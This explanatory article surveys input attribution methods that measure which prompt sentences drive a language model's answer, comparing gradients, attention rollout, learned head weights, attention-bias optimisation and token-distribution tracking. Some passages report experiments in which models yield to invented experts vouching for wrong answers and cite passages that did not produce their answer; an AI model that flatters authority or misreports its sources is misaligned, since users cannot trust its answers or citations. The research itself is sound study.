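# Measuring which prompt sentences drive a language model's answer

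## What it means for a sentence to drive an answer

Input attribution means estimating which parts of a prompt a language model's answer depends on. An attribution method takes a prompt and a model's answer to it, and returns a score for each word or sentence of the prompt. People use these scores to check whether an answer is based on the documents they supplied, to trace an error to a passage the model misread, and to find instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Different methods often return quite different scores for the same prompt and model, so researchers also build tests for the methods.

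*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that serves here as a running example. The prompt opens with a line of fiction, "The protagonist returns to the village after the winter storm", in which she also thinks about her father's death. The next line is school biology, "Photosynthesis primarily occurs in the leaves of the plant", where chloroplasts capture light. The prompt ends by asking which part of the plant photosynthesis mainly happens in, and the right answer is "leaves". Any reader can see which sentence is relevant to the question, but finding out whether that sentence affected the model requires a measurement method.

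### Tokens, probabilities and scores

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *ContextCite*). Researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A token's log-probability is 0 when its probability is 1, and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

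A difference in log-probability measures the ratio between two probabilities. If "leaves" has a probability of 0.80 with the full prompt and 0.40 without the photosynthesis sentence, its log-probability drops by ln 2, or about 0.69. A drop from 0.08 to 0.04 gives the same difference. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted how many sentences mattered to a response from Llama-3-8B, they considered a sentence relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the response's probability.

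The target token is the output token whose probability the method tries to explain. Pramanik and colleagues use the first token of the answer, so they explain $\log P(x_T \mid x_{<T})$, where $x_T$ is that token and $x_{<T}$ is everything before it. This keeps later words of the answer out of the explanation, but the first token may have little to do with the subject of the question. If a reply about plants begins with "The leaves", for example, the target token is "The". *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking multiple-choice questions and ending each prompt with "My answer is", so that the next token is the chosen letter. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the whole response, using the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens.

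An attribution score $a_i$ is a number for how much token $i$ of the prompt contributed to the target token. Attribution mass is the share of the total that falls on some part of the prompt. For a single token it is

$$m_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j},$$

and for a sentence it is the sum of the shares of its tokens. A token that scores 0.8 when all the scores add up to 2.9 holds about 28% of the mass.

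The result depends on which tokens are included in the denominator. Pramanik and colleagues scale the scores so that those of the two passages sum to 1, which excludes the question. Nguyen and colleagues exclude the framing text around a question, which can otherwise receive most of the highest scores. In one of their prompts to Qwen3-8B, the opening word "The" scored three times as high as the next token, and nine of the ten highest-scoring tokens were framing.

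### From tokens to sentences

Token scores usually combine several scores themselves. A model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and gradient-based methods score every number in the list. Nguyen and colleagues add these scores. *XU-RS* (2026) takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the gradient baseline in *ContextCite* adds their absolute values. *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit for attribution, lets users chain such steps, combining the scores within an embedding into a token score and the scores of word fragments into a score for the whole word.

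Getting from tokens to a sentence takes one more step, and the obvious candidates are the sum, the mean and the maximum. They can disagree. Treat each word of the running example as one token, so that the village sentence has 15 tokens and the photosynthesis sentence 13, and take some invented scores:

| Sentence and its scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis: 0.80 on "leaves", 0.05 on each other word | 1.40 | 0.108 | 0.80 |
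| Village, spread evenly: 0.10 on every word | 1.50 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Village, with a spike: 0.90 on "The", 0.02 on each other word | 1.18 | 0.079 | 0.90 |

If the village scores are even, the sum ranks the village sentence first, while the mean and the maximum rank the photosynthesis sentence first. If the village scores have the spike, only the maximum ranks the village sentence first. The even case is more troubling, because the village sentence gets 52% of the mass even though "leaves" scores eight times as high as any word about the village.

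Nguyen and colleagues found spikes of this kind using Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The first token of the prompt had the highest score in 37.4% of responses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but in only 0.1% on Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct, so the effect depends on the model. In the running example, the first token is in the village sentence.

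A sentence's score is often the sum of its tokens' scores. Liang and colleagues use the sum because their token scores add up to a measured change in log-probability, and the total stays the same however the tokens are grouped into sentences or passages. The attention baseline in *ContextCite* also sums over each sentence, as does *TokenShapley* (2025), which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Shapley values are guaranteed to add up across answer tokens, but the scores of a sentence's tokens may not add up to the score the sentence would get as a single player.

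Summing scores favours long passages, whose many tiny scores can add up to a large total. This matters for Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), the metric that Pramanik and colleagues introduced, because it subtracts one sum from another.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average the token scores in each sentence. This removes the advantage of length but dilutes the score of a sentence in which only one word matters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) measured this dilution in a related problem, tracing an output back to documents in the training data. With a gradient method called Grad-Dot, on a model trained on the Function Bindings dataset, scoring every token gave a recall of 0.01, while averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document gave 0.30. For most methods in that study,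 this change alone brought only small gains, and the large gains came from combining it with a different target quantity.

Methods that delete a whole sentence and watch the output skip the merging altogether.

### Influence, support and what a reader would mark

Suppose a method ranks the photosynthesis sentence first. The ranking could mean that the sentence influenced the model's output, so replacing it with other text would have changed that output. It could mean that the sentence supports the answer by giving good grounds for it. Or it could be a prediction of what a reader would underline when asked for the evidence. Writers on attribution switch between these meanings, which causes no problem in an easy example because the same sentence ranks first under all three.

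Support is a relation between two pieces of text. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge and colleagues (2023) call it corroborative attribution and observe that the set of supporting sources stays the same if a different model produces the same output. They call influence contributive attribution, which they defined for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the term to prompts. Influence depends on the model, so comparing the sentence with the answer cannot establish it.

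A sentence can influence an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model misinterprets a sentence in the prompt and produces a false statement. A search for support would find nothing in the prompt, but a search for influence should find the misread sentence. In a cruder example, Nguyen and colleagues added invented professors to the prompt who vouched for a wrong answer without giving an argument. When two such professors agreed, Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct chose the letter they named in 96% of cases.

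The opposite case is just as easy to construct. The photosynthesis sentence fully supports the answer "leaves", but deleting it may change almost nothing, because most models would give that answer with no biology in the prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the sentence's score can then fall close to zero.

A reader's underlining differs from both. If the prompt stated twice that photosynthesis happens in leaves, both statements would support the answer, but a reader asked to mark the minimum evidence would underline only one. Readers also tend to skip words that affect which answer is chosen but don't contain it. Liang and colleagues give the example of a passage that names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. The phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them is the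 answer. Changing that phrase could change the output, but few people would call it evidence.

Researchers grade explanations on faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. For attribution scores, both terms need narrower, measurable definitions. Faithfulness is then how well the scores match what changes the model's output, and plausibility is how well they match what a reader would mark as the evidence.

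Even in the narrow sense, there are several tests of faithfulness, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) collects several, including whether the highest-scoring tokens are enough to produce the prediction by themselves and whether the prediction depends on them.

An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, and vice versa. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg stress that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the prediction is correct. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. The reverse case gets less attention but matters more for the benchmarks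 in this field. If a model relied on an irrelevant sentence, a faithful method will give that sentence a high score, and anyone comparing the scores with the sentences a reader marked as important will count this as an error.

### Why citation metrics measure support

Many systems that answer from retrieved documents cite their sources, and automatic metrics grade those citations. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) audits eight of these metrics. Each compares a sentence of the answer with the cited evidence and estimates whether the evidence supports it. This kind of metric doesn't take the model that wrote the answer as an input, so it cannot detect whether the evidence influenced the answer, however good the metric becomes.

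Support alone is hard to score. One of the eight was a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It separated supported from unsupported sentences well on a dataset of short claims, with an AUROC of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a dataset of long-form answers, its AUROC fell to 0.53, while a simpler measure of text similarity reached 0.91.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) drew the distinction for citations. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer from its training and then cite a document that matches the answer. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the answer did not depend on the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same risk.

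Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for post-rationalization. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of the model's answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

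Planted words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the cited claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web text. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, so planting them caused the change. The experiment shows that matching words can decide where a citation points. It does not measure whether the Ledger passage had made the name "Heath Ledger" more probable, which is what an attribution score is meant to capture.

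### Scores with and without a sign

Some methods can return negative scores. DeltaTrace runs the model on the real prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the words under study, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those words. A word's score is positive if the word made the response more likely than it was with the blanked copy, and negative if it made the response less likely. In the running example, "chloroplasts" might score below zero if its presence in the prompt made the model more likely to answer "chloroplasts" and less likely to answer "leaves".

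Other scores, such as attention weights, are never negative. HETA's scores can't be either, because HETA multiplies and adds quantities that are all zero or more. *XU-RS* uses both an unsigned magnitude to rank the tokens and a signed sum to check against the measured change in output. An unsigned magnitude gives the strength of an effect but not its direction, so a word that strongly opposed the answer can rank level with one that strongly supported it.

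The difference becomes serious when someone converts scores into mass. In another example with invented signed scores, the positive scores in the village sentence add up to 0.6 and the negative ones to −1.0, for a net of −0.4. In the photosynthesis sentence, they add up to 1.2 and −0.7, for a net of 0.5.

| Rule for turning scores into shares | Village | Photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Divide net scores by the net total | −4.00 | 5.00 |
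| Set negative scores to zero, then divide | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Take absolute values, then divide | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Each row adds up to one, but only the lower two contain shares in the ordinary sense. The net total here is 0.1, and dividing by such a small number inflates the shares. Dividing by the net total can also reverse their order when the total is negative. If the negative scores in the village sentence came to −1.2 instead of −1.0, the net total would be −0.1. The village sentence would then get a "share" of 6 and photosynthesis −5, even though the village sentence's words had moved further against the answer.

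Real scores cancel in this way. Across 2.44 million token scores from Integrated Gradients, Nguyen and colleagues found that about half were negative, with the largest negative values mostly on punctuation and function words. They tested whether the experts' text received a larger share of the score when the model gave in to the experts than when it resisted. The difference was statistically significant in 57 of 75 comparisons when negative scores were set to zero, but in only 31 with net scores, which also sometimes made the share unstable or undefined. This is a good practical reason to drop the negative scores, but separating the two groups more often doesn't by itself make a measure more faithful.

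Walker and Ewetz also set negative scores to zero before scaling the scores to sum to one, because their method passes scores from each generated sentence to the next and negative values make the totals fluctuate. On Qwen3-8B, this clearly helped when the scores came from deleting sentences, but hardly helped when they came from combining attention with gradients. It also discards information, since a sentence whose words contribute 1.2 for the answer and 1.2 against it gets the same score as one whose words contribute 1.2 for it and nothing against it, even though the first sentence has no net effect on the answer's probability.

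## Methods that read gradients, attention and hidden states

Some attribution methods compute their scores from the model's internal values. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position in the text, and the updated list is that position's hidden state. Attention heads within each layer carry information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's hidden state by an output matrix to get one number, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

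Four of the five methods that score below zero on DSA are Integrated Gradients, attention rollout, hidden-state matching and the backward form of Token Distribution Dynamics. They compute different things, and each can fail in a different way.

These methods all need access to the model's internals. For closed models, *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same prompt and answer to an open model and uses that model's attention weights. This can help find supporting text, but the scores describe the open model, so they cannot establish what influenced the closed one.

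### Gradients at one point and along a path

If $f$ is the log-probability of the target token and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ measures how fast $f$ changes as each number in that embedding increases. A backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers, computes the gradients for all tokens at once.

The simplest score is the length of the gradient, or gradient norm, which measures sensitivity without direction. Input-times-gradient multiplies the embedding by the gradient, number by number, and adds up the results:

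$$a_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f.$$

This signed score estimates how much $f$ would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays the same as at the real prompt. The estimate can be badly wrong where $f$ curves.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, such as a blank embedding for every token. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

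$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. If the baseline is zero and the gradient stays constant along the path, the formula reduces to input-times-gradient.

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. This holds because the rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum over tokens of $(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f$, so integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the total change in $f$. If "leaves" has a probability of 0.05 on the baseline and 0.80 on the real prompt, the scores add up to ln 16, or about 2.77, though individual scores can be negative. The total also depends on the baseline. If the baseline gave "leaves" a probability of 0.40, the scores would add up to only 0.69.

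### The flat-region example

Pramanik and colleagues use a small function to argue that gradients and Integrated Gradients can both miss real influence:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2).$$

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise. At the point (0, 0), the input to ReLU is −2, so the output is zero. Small changes to $x_1$ or $x_2$ leave the output at zero, so both gradients are zero.

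Integrated Gradients from the baseline (−1, −1) to (0, 0) follows a path where the input to ReLU is $-4 + 2\alpha$, which rises from −4 to −2. Because this input stays negative, every gradient on the path is zero, and so are both scores. Yet moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients fails at (0, 0), because the inputs do affect the function just outside the flat region.

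But the output is zero at both ends of the path, so by completeness the scores must add up to zero. That total is correct because there is no change to explain. Completeness alone would allow scores of +3 and −3, but the function, the baseline and the input all treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike, so any method that respects this symmetry must give them equal scores, which means both are zero.

Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the baseline's output and the output at (0, 0). It doesn't measure whether the output would change at another input, such as the example's $x_1 = 2.1$. Pramanik and colleagues extend their argument to smooth functions, where gradients are tiny instead of exactly zero, but the same reply applies. If the gradients are tiny along the whole path, the output is nearly the same at both ends, so there is little difference to divide up.

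The same function does show real weaknesses at the input (2.1, 0), where the output is 0.1. With a baseline of (−1, −1), the input to ReLU along the path is $-4 + 4.1\alpha$, which is positive only for the last 2.4% of the path. Integrated Gradients then gives $x_1$ a score of 0.076 and $x_2$ 0.024. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives $x_1$ the full 0.1 and $x_2$ nothing. Both sets of scores sum to the output of 0.1, but they disagree on whether $x_2$ contributed, and the function provides no basis for choosing between the baselines. Input-times-gradient gives scores of 2.1 and 0, which sum to 21 times the output.

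Software also approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With 20 points at the midpoints of 20 equal steps, the last one falls at $\alpha = 0.975$, just before the output starts to rise at 0.9756, so both scores are zero. With the points at the ends of the steps, the total is 0.205, about twice the true value. Pramanik and colleagues are therefore right that Integrated Gradients can understate influence near sharp transitions, at least as people compute it in practice. Users can catch this error by checking whether the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

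### Jacobian Scopes

A log-probability isn't the only quantity whose gradient might be useful. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the final hidden state $y$, from which the model computes all its logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ records how every number in $y$ responds to every number in the embedding of token $t$. Computing all of it would take one backward pass for each number in $y$, which means thousands in a large model. They instead choose one direction $v$ and measure the response along it, which takes a single backward pass:

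$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2.$$

The score is a length, so it is never negative. There are three choices of $v$. Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of the output matrix, so the score is the norm of the gradient of that token's logit. On Llama-3.2 1B, it traced a prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and one of "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole probability distribution most. The usual measure of such a change, KL divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the real prompt is therefore zero for every token, so Liu and colleagues turn to the second-order term. For a small change $\delta$ to token $t$'s embedding, the divergence is approximately

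$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J_t^{\top} F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W,$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $p$ the list of output probabilities. Fisher Scope takes $v$ to be the leading eigenvector of $F$, the single direction along which the distribution is most sensitive. The matrix $F$ needs no further passes through the model. On Llama-3.2 1B, using 256 directions instead of one brought only a marginal improvement for 256 times as many backward passes.

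Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. A longer $y$ makes the distribution more peaked, so the score reflects a token's effect on the model's confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measuring how far the correct token's log-probability fell. They ran six Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and translating German to English. The best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but many of the gains were small. On LAMBADA with Llama-3.2 1B, Fisher Scope's combined score was −1.32, against −1.28 for input-times-gradient and −0.26 for removing random tokens, where more negative is better.

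Integrated Gradients scored best on translation with Gemma-3 4B, but it scored worse than input-times-gradient on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B (−0.69 versus −1.56). The completeness of Integrated Gradients evidently doesn't guarantee a good result in a removal test, and the ranking of methods depends on the model.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't use the target token, so in the running example both would return the same scores for "leaves" as for "roots". They can help find the words that matter at that point in the text, but they can't explain why the model preferred one answer to another. Even so, they often did better than methods that use the target token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are usually the ones its likely predictions depend on.

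### Attention rollout

At each position, each attention head averages information from that position and the ones before it, using weights that add up to one. A token can affect the answer through several steps. For example, a word in the middle of the prompt may take in information from "leaves", and the final position may then attend to that word. The weights in one layer would not show this path.

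Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to follow such chains. For each layer $\ell$, the method averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, so some information stays where it is, and rollout represents this by adding the identity matrix $I$. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the common version with equal parts of each:

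$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

The last row of $R$ contains the scores, which are never negative and add up to one.

For example, suppose a two-layer model processes a three-token prompt, and both layers have the same average attention weights. The second token gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to itself, and the third gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the three tokens in order. Adding the identity matrix and dividing by 2 makes the second token's row (0.3, 0.7, 0) and the third token's row (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Multiplying the two layers' matrices then gives the third token final scores of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36 for the three tokens. Of the first token's 0.25, 0.09 came through the second token.

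In models that generate text, this calculation favors the first token. That token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself and keeps any share that reaches it. Its share can only grow as the calculation works down through the layers, and with 32 layers like the ones in the example, it would exceed 99.99%. Real weights differ between layers, but they often add to this bias. Ding, Luo and colleagues describe attention sinks, where many positions put much of their attention on a few meaningless tokens, such as punctuation or the marker that begins the text.

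Rollout scores also depend on attention and not on the answer, so they are the same for "leaves" as for any other word the model might have produced next. In *AtMan* (2023), Deiseroth and colleagues adapted rollout to a generative model by adding the target to the end of the prompt and using attention only from the target's positions. When the prompt contained an image, they found large false peaks on the image's last two patches, possibly because each position can attend only to earlier ones.

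Multiplying the matrices also assumes that tokens mix in proportion to attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) spells out. But a real layer transforms information before passing it on, and a head can put a large weight on a token while copying almost nothing from it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how hidden states change.

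### Whether attention weights explain anything

Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights are a poor guide to what a model relied on. The weights correlated weakly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and Jain and Wallace could often change them a lot with little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that an attention weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better.

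The weak correlation between attention weights and gradients is only limited evidence against the weights, because gradients have problems too. The second finding is a stronger objection. If very different weights lead to the same output, a high weight on a word doesn't prove that the output depended on it. This holds even if the altered weights never arise in the trained model. The original weights would then accurately show where the model attended, but not whether attending there affected the output.

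For transformers, later evidence suggests that the quality of attention-based attributions depends heavily on which heads one reads. The 2024 ContextCite paper found that averaging attention over all heads gave good attributions for some models and very poor ones for others. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identifies a small set of heads whose weights reliably indicate the source of an answer copied from a document. Its method, AttnAttrib, uses only those heads.

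### Learning a weight for each attention head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the measured effects of removing text to learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. The score of a piece of the prompt $s$ is

$$a_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

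where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients can be negative, so the scores can be too.

To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts and removed random parts of each 32 times, giving every part an even chance of removal. They then chose the coefficients that made the summed scores of the remaining parts track the answer's probability most closely. They fit the coefficients once for each model and then apply them to new prompts without further removals.

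One example in the AT2 paper is a question about the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, based on a report of an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and listed all three of his field goals. One attention head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly the three distances, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated text. Averaging the weights of all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 gave high scores to words related to the answer, much like a method that removed parts of this prompt 256 times.

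The pattern held in larger tests on four datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 performed about as well as methods that need many removals for every prompt, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Its coefficients worked nearly as well when fitted on a general set of instructions as when fitted on the task itself, and coefficients fitted on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

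AT2 is a good answer to Jain and Wallace's objection because it checks attention against what happens when text is removed, instead of assuming that attention measures influence. However, its coefficients are averages over many prompts, so a head that matters only in rare cases may get too little weight. If the target is the first token of the answer, the attention weights are fixed before the model picks that token, so AT2, like rollout, would give the same scores whichever token the model picked.

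### Optimising attention for one answer

Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) ties the scores to a specific answer by changing the model's attention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), got the idea from prompts that contained three contradictory passwords. The model usually gave the first. When they increased its attention to the message with the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

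ABO gives each prompt token $j$ an adjustable bias $\alpha_j$ and adds it to the token's attention score before the softmax, in every head and layer. A bias of $\alpha_j$ multiplies the token's attention relative to other tokens by $e^{\alpha_j}$, so a bias of 0.69 doubles it. The method then searches for the biases that minimise

$$-\log p(\text{target token} \mid \text{prompt}, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j).$$

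The first term rewards biases that make the target token more probable. The second term is a penalty that uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to map each bias to a number between 0 and 1, so it discourages large biases on tokens that don't help. The constant $\lambda$, which Zhang and colleagues set between 0.1 and 1, balances the two terms. They also tried a separate bias for every head and layer, but this made the search unstable without improving the scores.

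The attribution scores are the magnitudes of the learned biases, scaled to sum to one. The penalty pushes the biases of unhelpful tokens down, possibly far below zero, in which case taking absolute values would give those tokens high scores.

Zhang and colleagues report that ABO did better than six other methods, including AT2, at finding a message hidden in a long text. They also deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from prompts for a question-answering task. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly when they used ABO to score the tokens, and 36.2% when they used AT2. With only 10% deleted, the results were almost the same, at 82.3% and 82.1%.

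Still, a bias measures the effect of attending more to a token, which may differ from how much the model originally used it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' error corrections, a model failed to use the word "remaining" in a maths problem about dance classes and answered 55%. Extra attention to that word changed the answer to 60%, which is correct. The word had a large potential effect because the model had not used it. ABO could similarly give a high score to a sentence that would support the model's answer but that the model hardly used.

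### Matching hidden states

Phukan and colleagues proposed a method in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (2024) that Pramanik and colleagues call Peering, or PML. It looks for the part of the prompt whose hidden states most resemble those of the answer. As Ding, Luo and colleagues describe it, the method averages the hidden states of the answer span at a middle layer and does the same for a window that slides across the documents. It then compares the two averages by cosine similarity:

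$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The window with the highest similarity becomes the evidence. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, but a negative value only means that two vectors point in opposing directions, not that the window made the answer less likely.

In the running example, the hidden state at "leaves" in the answer would probably resemble the one at "leaves" in the photosynthesis sentence. But the similarity could be just as high if the model had ignored that sentence, so the method is better suited to finding support than to measuring influence. It was also tested on finding support, using data in which human annotators had labelled the passage containing the evidence for each answer span.

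Pramanik and colleagues add that matching works mainly when the answer repeats the source word for word, and poorly when it paraphrases. Ding, Luo and colleagues point out that averaging over a span blurs the details of its words. They also note that a hidden state contains nothing about the text that follows it, so in "one million dollars in 2012", the state at "one" has no information about dollars or the year. They replace the averages with attention weights for each token and use a grammatical parse to add related words from the same statement. On Llama-2-7B Chat and Qwen2-7B Instruct, their method found the labelled evidence more often than hidden-state matching did on both of their datasets.

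### Reading predictions at every position

A model normally uses its output matrix only at the last position, to predict the next token. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies it at every position. The paper's method, Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD), tracks how the prediction changes as the text gets longer. It compares a target token with an alternative, because different words can matter for different comparisons. In "Amanda was respected by some", "some" favours "waitresses" over "waitress", and "respected" favours "waitresses" over "picture".

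The forward version takes the difference between the two tokens' probabilities after the first $i$ tokens and credits token $i$ with the latest change:

$$r_i = p_i(w_t) - p_i(w_a), \qquad c_i = r_i - r_{i-1}, \qquad c_1 = r_1.$$

Adding up the TDD-forward scores cancels the intermediate terms and leaves $r_n$, the difference at the end of the prompt. The scores therefore divide the final preference exactly into positive and negative shares.

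The way it divides them is questionable. Suppose the running example has no alternative token, so $r_i$ is just the probability of "leaves". After "Photosynthesis primarily occurs in the", the model might give "leaves" a probability of 0.30. Once "leaves" appears, the next word is likely to be "of", and the probability of another "leaves" falls to nearly zero. TDD-forward would then give "the" a score of roughly +0.30 and "leaves", the actual evidence, about −0.30. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that ordinary language patterns affect these intermediate predictions.

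TDD-backward avoids this by always predicting from the end of the prompt. It starts with the last token, adds the preceding tokens one at a time, and scores each by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the question alone gives "leaves" a probability of 0.60, adding the photosynthesis sentence raises it to 0.95, and adding the village sentence lowers it to 0.94. The photosynthesis sentence then scores 0.35 and the village sentence −0.01. These scores also add up to the final value, but they depend on the order of the text. If two sentences both contained the answer, the one nearer the end of the prompt would get most of the credit. A third version, TDD-bidirectional, adds the forward and backward scores.

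Pramanik and colleagues object that TDD confuses correlation with causation. The objection is fair for TDD-forward, which uses predictions from the middle of the prompt that play no part in choosing the answer, but less fair for TDD-backward, whose scores measure how the model's output changes when its input is changed.

Feng and colleagues tested TDD on 11 sets of short, unfinished sentences. They began with blank tokens, put back the highest-scoring words first, and measured how strongly the model favoured the target over the alternative. On Llama-2-7B, TDD-bidirectional scored 65.5, TDD-backward 63.7 and TDD-forward 62.8, compared with 60.0 for Integrated Gradients and 59.1 for attention rollout. The TDD versions also scored highest on GPT-2 large, GPT-J, BLOOM and Pythia. When TDD-backward was given no alternative, its score fell from 70.5 to 67.5 on GPT-2 large but hardly changed on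 Llama-2-7B. Prompts such as "Joel complains about those" are far shorter than a pair of passages with a question, so the results provide little evidence about how well TDD handles distractors.

### Computing cost

The costs below are for a single target token. A forward pass is one run of the model on the prompt.

| Method | Can scores be negative? | Do scores depend on the target token? | Passes for each prompt |
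|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | Yes | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward for each point on the path |
| Jacobian Scopes | No | Semantic Scope only | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attention rollout | No | No | 1 forward |
| AT2 | Yes | Not for the first answer token | 1 forward, after training |
| ABO | No, after scaling | Yes | 50 to 200 optimisation steps |
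| Hidden-state matching | Yes, but the sign is not a direction of influence | Yes | 1 forward |
| TDD-forward | Yes | Yes | 1 forward |
| TDD-backward | Yes | Yes | 1 forward for each prompt token |

Liu and colleagues used 20 points for Integrated Gradients, which makes it take about 20 times as much computation as input-times-gradient. The time a backward pass takes also varies. In one of their examples it took 0.027 seconds, less than half the 0.069 seconds of the forward pass, because they computed no gradients for the model's own parameters. Timings by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry for Llama-3.1-8B imply that a backward pass takes roughly four times as long as a forward pass.

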